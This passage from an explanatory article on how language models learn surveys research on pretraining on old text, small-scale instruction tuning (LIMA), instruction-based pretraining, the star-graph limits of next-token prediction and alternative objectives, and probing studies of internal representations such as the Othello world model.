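| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 (largest) | 2017 | 1.5 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM and GPT-2 score about the same on ARC-Challenge, but both are barely above chance, so the result is weak evidence of the reasoning ability that Luo and colleagues infer from it. TypewriterLM's results are more convincing on the easier science questions and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday situations. Part of its deficit on HellaSwag comes from modern wording. When the team rewrote questions on timeless subjects in the style of the 1800s, GPT-2's lead shrank from 12 points to about 1.

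Base models trained on old text also have trouble answering direct questions. When asked what a historical event was and when it happened, talkie's base version gave a fully correct answer for only 2.9% of events before its cutoff. After post-training, which included feedback from a modern Claude model, the figure was 34.5%. TypewriterLM's instruction tuning limited modern influence more strictly, using about 1,000 examples whose responses contained almost only words from the old source passages. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons, judged by a modern model, with GPT-1900, another model trained on old text that had learned from responses written freely by modern models.

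Both corpora contain some text from after their cutoff dates. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and TypewriterLM gave correct information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the Civil Rights Act information to a long-running periodical that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue.

Text from before computers also contains many instructions. Levine and colleagues made their first instruction-tuning set from cookbooks, etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. Luo and colleagues took some of their dialogues from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers. Experiments with models trained on old text can show that prompting does not depend on chatbot transcripts or programming forums, but those models have still been trained on many instructions.

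## Experiments that add instructions or change the objective

Researchers can control how many instructions they add to a corpus, though a natural corpus without any is hard to find. They can also replace next-token prediction with another objective.

### Training on 1,000 examples

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on tens of thousands of prompts. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether far fewer would be enough. They trained Meta's LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens. They used the ordinary instruction tuning loss and no reinforcement learning.

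Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the examples, wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for short fiction 150, and an academic collection of language tasks 50. The researchers wrote the other 200. They wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant, so they dropped first-person forum answers and changed wikiHow's usual opening, "This article...", to "The following answer...".

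Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's response better or equally good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with human feedback) | 65% |

Ties count in LIMA's favour here, so GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA outright. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. Zhou and colleagues rated 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and judged 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. LIMA failed on 4 of 20 prompts unlike any training example, but the sample was too small to tell whether unfamiliar requests were harder. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its training examples was one, and adding 30 conversations made it much better at this.

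They explain these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training, which they call alignment, teaches it which format to use with people. In further tests on a 7-billion-weight model, better responses and more varied prompts helped, but more examples of the same kind might not.

### A fixed prompt, and responses without requests

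*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes URIAL, a method that leaves a base model's weights unchanged and puts the same fixed prompt before every request. This considerably narrowed the gap between base models and their post-trained versions. The study also found that the two kinds of model had the same most probable next token at most positions.

That agreement is easy to over-interpret, because two models could agree on 95% of tokens and still differ on the few that determine whether the user gets an answer. Once a context contains the first half of a helpful answer, a base model will tend to complete it, as it would any page that began that way. GPT-3 went wrong on the prompt about the frog at the very start, when it wrote another assignment instead of a story.

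In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), John Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on responses alone, without the requests. For the request about the boiling point of water, the training text would be only "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", just as in pretraining. The models still followed instructions, though less well than models trained on full pairs. This training can teach a model what responses look like but not which response belongs to which request, so the model must have learned that connection in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on requests and responses of one narrow kind, such as poems, and these models then followed very different instructions, such as requests for recipes.

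### How much the tuning taught

The small number of examples in LIMA is weaker evidence for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis than it looks, because a thousand examples could teach a model much more than a format. Suppose one web document in 1,000 has the form of a helpful answer to a request. Selecting such documents takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. LIMA's responses total roughly 685,000 tokens. If each token gave the model only a tenth of a bit of new information, the total would be nearly 7,000 times the information needed to select the format. Training also went over the examples several times and could change any of the weights.

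The fixed prompt is better evidence because it changes no weights, so anything a base model does with this prompt is something it could already do in the right context. The response-only results fit with this, as does Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that training on prompts alone often improved instruction following. If either half of the data helps without the other, the pairing of prompts with responses can't be the main thing the model learns from the data.

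The results with poems and recipes are consistent with two explanations. The base model may already have been able to answer all kinds of requests and needed only a little tuning, or training on poems may have taught it something general, about answering the user and then stopping, that carried over to recipes. The range of the tuning data doesn't show how far its effects reach. LIMA's 1,000 examples included just 13 unsafe or hostile requests with full or partial refusals, and the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Without the base model's score on those prompts, it is unclear how much of this safe behavior came from the 13 examples.

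Preference tests also reward tone and layout, the easiest things to change. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this research and concludes that much of the gap between base models and assistants lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. The evidence for the hypothesis is good for format and the habit of answering. It is much less informative about current assistants, which have gone through long reinforcement learning on hard problems.

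These experiments also do not show that a model could learn to answer requests by training on text that contains no instructions. The base models had all trained on web text that included pages with instructions, such as forum threads and worksheets.

### Instructions throughout pretraining

If a few instructions after pretraining help so much, developers might do better to use them from the start. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues proposed Instruction Pre-Training, in which a model generates questions and answers about each document in the corpus. The documents, with these questions and answers attached, become the pretraining text.

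Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, replaced the documents altogether with requests and answers. They collected about 18 million requests typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and turned each into a template with blanks. A small model matched the templates to documents. Another filled in the blanks and marked the passages that answered the request, with at least 80% of each answer copied from the document. A third graded the results, and the team kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5. One mailing-list message, in which someone defends not flossing after every meal, became the question "what effects does diabetes have?", with an answer about gum disease and dry mouth.

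The pairs of requests and answers drawn from the corpus never took up more tokens than the original text, so the team could compare models trained on equal amounts of data. The models still learned to predict tokens, but the tokens now came from these pairs. The table gives accuracy on MixEval, which combines questions from standard tests.

| Weights | Training data | Plain documents | Cheng and colleagues' method | FineInstructions |
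|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 23 billion tokens, used four times | 17.8% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| 300 million | 300 billion tokens | 18.5% | not tested | 31.9% |
| 1.8 billion | 300 billion tokens | 24.0% | not tested | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 300 billion tokens | 33.0% | not tested | 42.6% |

Plain pretraining did worse than training on instructions at every size, and the smallest model trained on instructions nearly matched the largest one trained on documents. The results on open-ended requests were closer. An AI judge preferred the FineInstructions model's response to the plain model's 65% of the time at 300 million weights, 64% at 1.8 billion and 59% at 7 billion. On MT-Bench-101, which grades responses out of 10, the plain 7-billion-weight model scored 4.4 and the FineInstructions model 4.3.

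The MixEval results look different when one separates them by type of question. These are for the models with 1.8 billion weights and 300 billion tokens:

| Part of MixEval | What it requires | Plain documents | FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recalling a fact | 20.4% | 20.9% |
| MMLU | Choosing among options on school and university subjects | 28.0% | 45.2% |
| ARC | Choosing among options on school science | 20.9% | 49.5% |
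| DROP | Answering from a given passage | 13.6% | 38.0% |

The plain model recalled facts just as well. It did worse on questions that supply options or a passage, and on MMLU it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Much of the advantage thus seems to lie in making use of a question, an ability that LIMA's examples or a few demonstrations in the prompt might also supply. On the smaller corpus, though, recall improved as well, from 3.2% to 13.2%. Patel and colleagues read samples of the output and found few malformed replies from any model, so bad formatting alone does not explain the difference. They did not report what happens when the plain model also gets a short round of instruction tuning, as every assistant does, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would last.

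The two training sets have the same number of tokens but differ in other ways. Llama 3.3, an assistant with 70 billion weights, produced the examples used to train the smaller models in the pipeline, and the pipeline leaves out page footers and other text that doesn't answer anything. But having a model rewrite the text isn't enough by itself, since documents that a model had only rephrased scored 22.8%, slightly below plain documents. A set with a narrower range of generated questions scored 27.1%, so the variety of real requests seems to matter.

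Patel and colleagues concede that plain pretraining probably gives lower perplexity on ordinary documents. Each model did best at what its training text contained. For a small model meant only to answer questions, including instructions from the start of training looks like the better use of a fixed number of tokens. It is still unknown whether this holds for models with hundreds of billions of weights trained on trillions of tokens.

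### The path-finding test

All these models still learned by predicting the next token. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used a small puzzle to show how that objective can fail even with plenty of suitable data. The puzzle uses star-shaped graphs, with a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, then the numbers of the start node and of a goal node at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal.

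Suppose a graph has five arms of four nodes each. The path from the start, 7, to the goal, 90, is 7, 31, 4, 58, 90, and the other arms begin with 12, 25, 66 and 83. During training, the context always contains the true earlier steps, so the four predictions after the start differ greatly in difficulty.

| Target | Path so far in the context | What the model needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7 | What comes before 90 (58), before 58 (4), and before 4 (31) |
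| 4 | 7, 31 | What comes after 31 |
| 58 | 7, 31, 4 | What comes after 4 |
| 90 | 7, 31, 4, 58 | What comes after 58 |

Only the first step requires looking ahead. For each later step, the model can look up a single connection in the list and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

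Three models were trained on 200,000 graphs until they reproduced every training path, then tested on new graphs of the same shape.

| Model | Two arms | Five arms | Ten arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 49.8% | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, already pretrained | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Mamba, a different type of network, from scratch | 48.5% | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Guessing the arm | 50% | 20% | 10% |

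The models had learned to follow an arm but not to choose the one that led to the goal. When the researchers put a random first step into the context on the five-arm graphs, the models followed the arm containing that step to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it was the correct arm.

Further training did not fix this. Well-predicted tokens produce almost no gradient, so once the shortcut works, only the first step is left to learn from. Partial progress on that step does not improve the prediction. Suppose the network could carry out each of the three backward look-ups with any of ten simple operations, only one of which is right. There are 1,000 combinations, and a network with two correct operations predicts the first step no better than one with none. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow, and the model can lower its training loss by memorising the graphs instead.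 Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, and it scored 18.9%. The easy tokens therefore do no direct harm, but the shortcut prevents them from helping the model learn the first step.

This differs from the better-known objection that small errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A program that checks the output and backtracks could repair such errors, because the model would still predict the right continuation most of the time. In the star graphs, the model gets the first step wrong and hasn't learned a better answer, so backtracking wouldn't help. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, accuracy stayed high even on arms of about 40 nodes.

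### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer. When the model writes 90, 58, 4, 31, 7, each step is a single look-up. All three models scored at least 99% on the five-arm graphs this way, though only the order of the tokens had changed and the networks and loss were the same as before.

Another remedy, teacherless training, keeps the order of the steps but replaces the earlier ones in the input with copies of a dummy token. The network then has to predict the whole path from the graph alone and can't use the shortcut. After this training, GPT-2 Large scored 99.0% on graphs with five arms. Its accuracy rose first on the steps nearest the goal, which suggests that it learned to work backwards. The two models trained from scratch scored 0% because they could not fit the training data without the shortcut.

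Smaller changes can also be enough. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and then varied how the puzzle was presented. When each arm's connections were listed together and in order, and the question came before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. When the question came after the graph instead, 9% of runs succeeded on five arms. When the connections were fully shuffled, none did, wherever the question was placed.

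In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) later kept the connections shuffled and found several other changes that let ordinary next-token training succeed on small graphs, though none worked well on larger ones. They included hiding some of the earlier steps at random, training on arms that branch, using arms of different lengths, and letting the goal be any node on the arm, not just the last. The last two changes don't remove the shortcut. Frydenlund attributes the changes' success to their including easier versions of the same problem. A goal two steps from the start needs only one backward look-up, and a model that has learned that look-up can extend it to three steps, then four.

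In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far models get without such easier versions. They asked each model only for the first step, trained it on arms of a single length, and counted any result clearly above chance as a success.

| Model | Longest arm with above-chance results |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 nodes |
| Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned | 3 nodes |
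| GPT-4o and Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned | 5 nodes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), examples in the prompt and written reasoning turned off | 7 nodes |

Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-arm graphs had arms of four nodes, one more than the smaller models in this table could handle, so the two sets of results largely agree. The models seem to have more trouble finding the method than carrying it out. The larger models could not learn from arms of six to eight nodes, but they scored above chance on those lengths after training on arms of five. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, looked ahead at least 15 steps. When the team trained models to write out the backward steps before answering, the models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 weight updates.

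### Whether ordinary text has this structure

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem. In their example, Bob turns against a friend, Alex, and fails. The reader later learns that Bob was a double agent and failed on purpose. The author had to plan the secret before writing the betrayal, just as the path-finder has to start from the goal. But a model in training sees the betrayal and the confession before it predicts the explanation, so it can fit the explanation by simple deduction. It might never learn to plan the betrayal with the secret in mind, and instead write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

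Frydenlund thinks the worry is unfounded, or at least very limited, because these minor changes make the puzzle learnable. Star graphs lack nearly everything that makes prose predictable. Their node numbers have no meaning, all the arms look alike, and every problem has the same depth. Web text contains mysteries ranging from two-line riddles to novels, as well as plot summaries that reveal the solution first. If a model needs easier versions of a problem, ordinary text has plenty of them.

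Training on ordinary text also rewards some preparation for later tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. Reducing the loss on a later token therefore also adjusts those earlier computations, even if they don't help predict the immediate next token.

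The larger models tested by Xu and colleagues had some ability to look ahead before any training on star graphs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that normal training prevents it entirely. But these models had also been through post-training, and their depth was modest. The dispute remains open for ordinary text, because nobody has shown whether next-token training makes language models write worse stories by limiting their ability to look ahead. The star-graph experiments do show that next-token prediction can miss a simple solution when the text provides no easier steps towards it.

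### Predicting several tokens at once

Several groups have tried to strengthen the training incentive for models to look ahead. Most of their methods keep next-token prediction and add to it.

| Objective | What the network learns to predict | Is next-token prediction still included? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | The next token and one or more after it | Yes |
| Latent lookahead | The next several tokens, after extra internal steps | Yes |
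| Next implicit token prediction | The next token and a vector that represents it | Yes |
| Masked diffusion | Hidden tokens anywhere in the text | No |

Multi-token prediction, in the form that Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the network several output layers on top of the same transformer. After "Water boils at", one output layer predicts " 100" and another predicts " degrees" without being able to see " 100". With k output layers, the loss is

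L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_m ln p_m(x_(t+m) | x_1 … x_t)

where m runs from 1 to k and p_m is the probability from output layer m. With k = 1 this is the ordinary loss. When the trained model generates text, the software can ignore the extra output layers and use only the one for the next token.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on star graphs with two arms, using transformers with 16 million weights. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% after 500,000 training graphs.

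To find out why, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest such graph, where the path is start, middle, goal. At the start node, the extra output layer has to predict the goal, which is already in the prompt. This trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node that comes before the goal in the list of connections, which is the correct first step. Ordinary training mixes the signals to the two layers, so neither gets a clear training signal for its part of the solution. The team found the same backward attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on five-arm graphs.

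Another experiment used graphs that branch at every step, where the single look-up no longer works. Ordinary next-token training then began to succeed as the data and the model grew, although multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. The shortcut therefore explains only part of the difference.

The benefit also depends on the task. In 3-SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 28.2% with two output layers and 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and accuracy with the same three setups was 60.3%, 60.4% and 64.9%. Both tasks require the model to work out much of the solution before it writes the first token, so it isn't obvious why accuracy improved so much more in 3-SAT.

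These models were trained on one type of puzzle. For general language models, Huang and colleagues report that multi-token prediction has substantially improved results on mathematics and programming tests, and that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from 2024, have adopted it. DeepSeek-V3 makes the extra predictions in sequence instead of in parallel. It shows that the method is practical at large scale, but it differs from other models in many ways, so we can't tell from its abilities how much multi-token prediction contributed.

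*Thinking into the Future* (2026) proposes giving the network more computation as well as more targets. At chosen positions, the network feeds its own internal vectors back into the context for several steps before it outputs a token, and training compares the result of each step with one of the tokens that actually follow. The method clearly beat ordinary next-token training on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning test called ProsQA, all of which are designed to reward looking ahead.

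### Text diffusion

Masked diffusion models drop the left-to-right order. During training, the program hides random tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. For the example sentence, the network might receive "Water", a blank, " at 100", another blank and " Celsius", and have to predict " boils" and " degrees". To generate text, the model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, often beginning with those it can predict most confidently. It still learns from plain text by assigning probabilities to tokens, without labels or explicit instructions.

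A star graph suits this method because the network can fill in the path backwards from the goal. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models solved the graph with five arms, while a next-token model memorised its training examples and solved only one in five new ones. The diffusion model lost its advantage when it had to complete the text in blocks from left to right. It then had to predict the first token of each block from the preceding text alone, and could only guess. The advantage therefore seems to come from the freedom to choose the order, which agrees with the success of reversed paths.

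Star graphs are a favourable case. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), which compares how diffusion and next-token models learn to look ahead, uses them because they contain a single decision and are much harder to solve in one direction than the other. Most prose has no such easy direction, and a result on graphs can't show which method learns more from a trillion tokens of web pages. The result does show that predicting the same tokens in a different way can produce an ability that next-token prediction failed to produce.

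### Predicting representations

Other researchers have kept the next token as the target but trained the model to predict more than its identity. The ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities computed from the network's final vector. When the model is already confident, many different vectors give almost the same probabilities, so the loss only partly determines the vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked these vectors during ordinary pretraining in *NITP* and found that they became more alike and spread over fewer independent directions. The researchers suspected that this made the models generalise less well.

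Their method, next implicit token prediction, adds a second target. After "Water boils at 100 degrees", the network has to predict " Celsius" as usual, and also the vector that one of its own early layers will produce at " Celsius". The team chose an early layer because it has already combined the token with some of its context. The word "bank" has a single embedding, but an early layer gives it different vectors in texts about rivers and about money. The full loss is

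L_total = L_next-token + λ (1 − cos(P(h_t), z_(t+1)))

Here h_t is the final vector at position t, P is a small added network, z_(t+1) is the early-layer vector for the next token, and λ weights the new term. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Gradients from the new term do not flow into the target, z_(t+1), so training does not directly adjust it to make it easier to match.

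The team tried this on language models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. The largest model's accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 6.4 on a reading test called C3, and 4.3 on CommonsenseQA. Training needed about 2% more computation, but generation needed no extra, because the software can discard the added network after training. These results are more relevant to general ability than a result on star graphs, because the models were general language models and the tests covered ordinary knowledge and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues note that other recent proposals train extra output layers to predict a compressed summary of the coming text.

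Gains of this size suggest that next-token prediction does not extract everything useful from a corpus, at least in models with up to 9 billion weights. However, the new term can't replace the next-token loss, because only that loss trains the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the vocabulary, and the model needs those scores to produce text.

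## What is found inside trained models

The pretraining loss depends only on a network's output probabilities, so it doesn't specify how the network computes them. Sutskever's argument about the detective novel implies that a good predictor must represent the events behind a text. To test such claims, researchers examine the vectors inside trained networks and sometimes alter them to see how the output changes.

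### Probes and interventions

One of Wang's theorems concerned probes, the simple classifiers that researchers fit to a network's internal vectors. To build one, researchers run many texts through a finished network, save the vectors from one layer, label each with a property of the text (such as whether a noun is singular or plural), and train the probe to predict the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies the vector x by a single matrix W:

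probe(x) = softmax(Wx)

A non-linear probe has an extra layer, so it can pick up more complicated patterns.

A probe can be accurate even if the network does not use the property. The vectors retain a lot of information about the input, and a powerful probe might compute the property from that information on its own. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

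Interventions are a more direct test of whether information encoded in a network affects its output. Researchers change a vector partway through the computation so that it encodes a different value, let the remaining layers run, and check the output. If changing "singular" to "plural" in the vector for a noun also changes the predicted verb from "is" to "are", the network was using that information.

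### The Othello experiment

These methods are easiest to apply when researchers know exactly what process produced the training data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose the board game Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves does not record.

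The team trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, using ordinary next-token prediction. Each token was the number of the square where a player placed a disc. The four centre squares of the 64-square board are filled at the start, so the vocabulary had 60 tokens. The data did not include the rules, which player made each move, or which squares were neighbours.

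On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% after the researchers retrained the network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

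| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 110,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its extra power does not account for the 1.7%.

To test whether the network used this information, the team changed the colour of one square in its vectors. They used gradient descent, but on the vector x instead of the weights:

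x′ = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

Here B′ is the board with one square changed, L is the probe's loss, and α is the step size. They repeated this update at the last position in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise have brought back information about the old board through attention.

For an altered board with N legal moves, the researchers compared those moves with the network's N most probable moves, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left the vectors unchanged. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. These last results are the strongest evidence in the study, because the network's predictions followed the rules even on boards that no sequence of moves in the training data could have produced.

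The training data also affected how the network used the board. A move predicted by the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the discs that made it legal, while the network trained on championship games also used many other discs, as one would expect when the players were trying to win.

### A simpler code for the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network stores the board in a linear form. It encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and these roles swap after every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for colours reached only 75.0%. Li and colleagues had concluded that the form was non-linear because their linear probes, which tested for colour, did badly.

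A linear probe adds up evidence from different parts of a vector. Converting "mine" to "black" requires reversing the meaning of that evidence on every other move, which the non-linear probe could do but addition alone can't. The linear probe failed because the researchers had not yet guessed how the network encoded the board.

The discovery also made interventions simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's vectors. This averaged 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the 0.12 from the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction averaged 0.02 errors.

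The internal board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. However, changing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using it.

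Other types of network give similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy, and find that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### Planetary orbits

A model can predict accurately without learning the rules that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens from simulated solar systems. Each token gave a planet's horizontal or vertical coordinate, rounded to one of 7,000 values. The model's average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

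Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the model had learned something like this law, the team trained it further to output the force. They reasoned that a model already computing forces, or the quantities behind them, should learn to do so from a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

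The researchers also trained the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions in each of five samples. It found a different formula every time, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

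This comparison shows that the search can find the law when the predictions follow it, although the nearest-neighbour method had an easier task because the researchers gave it the relevant quantities. The search returns a formula for any set of numbers, so it seems more natural to conclude that the model had no consistent law of force than that it had five different ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three assistants from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's positions and ten true values of the force, without identifying the values as forces. The predictions for the other positions were mostly poor, although the models' training data certainly included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems and provides little evidence about newer models.

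Decades before Newton, Johannes Kepler predicted planetary orbits very accurately by describing them as ellipses, without any theory of force. The planets in the simulation did not affect each other, so ellipses would have predicted their paths just as accurately as Newton's law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) also found a problem with the tokens. Each of the 7,000 values for a coordinate starts training with a random embedding, so the network starts with no information about which values are close together in space. In the original model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A circular orbit appeared in the embeddings as four blurry clouds, which would make it hard to compute distances or forces.

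They therefore trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding some noise to the context to make the predictions more stable, and probed the models for ellipses and forces.

| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A network that sees a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. A network that sees only two positions has to work out how the planet's motion is about to change, which requires the force. In this case, the long-context networks, which used the older, geometric description of orbits, made more accurate predictions.

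Liu and colleagues did not use interventions, so their probes show what information was present but not how the networks used it. Their networks also predicted coordinates directly, with a squared-error loss, instead of assigning probabilities to tokens. Even so, the results suggest that Vafa and colleagues' model failed to learn Newton's law because its tokens made distances hard to compute and its task did not require forces.

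### Which boards the network keeps apart

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how the networks labelled other sequences of moves. A network that generalised by board would give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

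The transformer the researchers had pretrained on Othello did no better at this than an untrained one. It tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong also often had the same legal moves as the correct ones.

This is compatible with the high accuracy of the probes, because a probe tests whether information is present, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it generalises from a few examples. Their results also show that the information was useful for new tasks. When they trained the transformer to judge which player had more discs, pretraining on Othello raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%.

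Rofin and colleagues explain why a network represents some squares better than others. A square can be irrelevant to the next move and still matter later in the game. They distinguish three routes by which training can lead a network to encode such a feature:

- *Direct learning*: the feature helps predict the immediate next token.
- *Pre-caching*: through attention, the loss on a later token rewards computing the feature early.
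- *Circuit sharing*: the feature is useful at some other position, and because the network uses the same weights everywhere, it computes the feature here as well.

The three parts of the gradient add up to the whole:

∇L = ∇L_direct + ∇L_pre-cached + ∇L_shared

To measure them, the researchers trained a network, used probes to find how it encoded each feature, and then repeated the training run exactly. At every step of the second run, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final encoding. For Othello, the 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each route were:

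| Route | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares with no effect on the next move, the direct influence could be zero, but the other two influences were positive, so the network learned those squares too, though less reliably. This is consistent with both the accuracy of the probes and the network's tendency to confuse boards that have the same legal moves.

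The team also blocked these routes in simple artificial tasks. In one, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated whichever token had been most frequent. Tracking the most frequent token doesn't help predict the random half, but ordinary networks tracked it there anyway. Networks trained without pre-caching and circuit sharing encoded it much less reliably. Another task required the network to find which token most often followed "A". Without pre-caching, the two-layer networks could not learn this task, because the first layer had to prepare information that only became useful later.

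In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching, in which a model prepares at one token for predicting later ones, raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. If these losses are in nats, perplexity rose from about 13 to 27. Yet probes could still read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well with or without pre-caching. Simple grammar apparently helps enough with predicting the next token for a network to learn it directly, while other aspects of a story depend on preparing for later tokens.

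### Planning a rhyme

Preparing for a later token is useful when writing a rhyming couplet, because the last word of the second line has to both rhyme and fit the sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

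To find out when "rabbit" entered the computation, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Claude using 30 million features. A feature is a direction in the network's vectors that is active only in certain contexts, and many are easy to interpret. The researchers traced which features contributed to the final word and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

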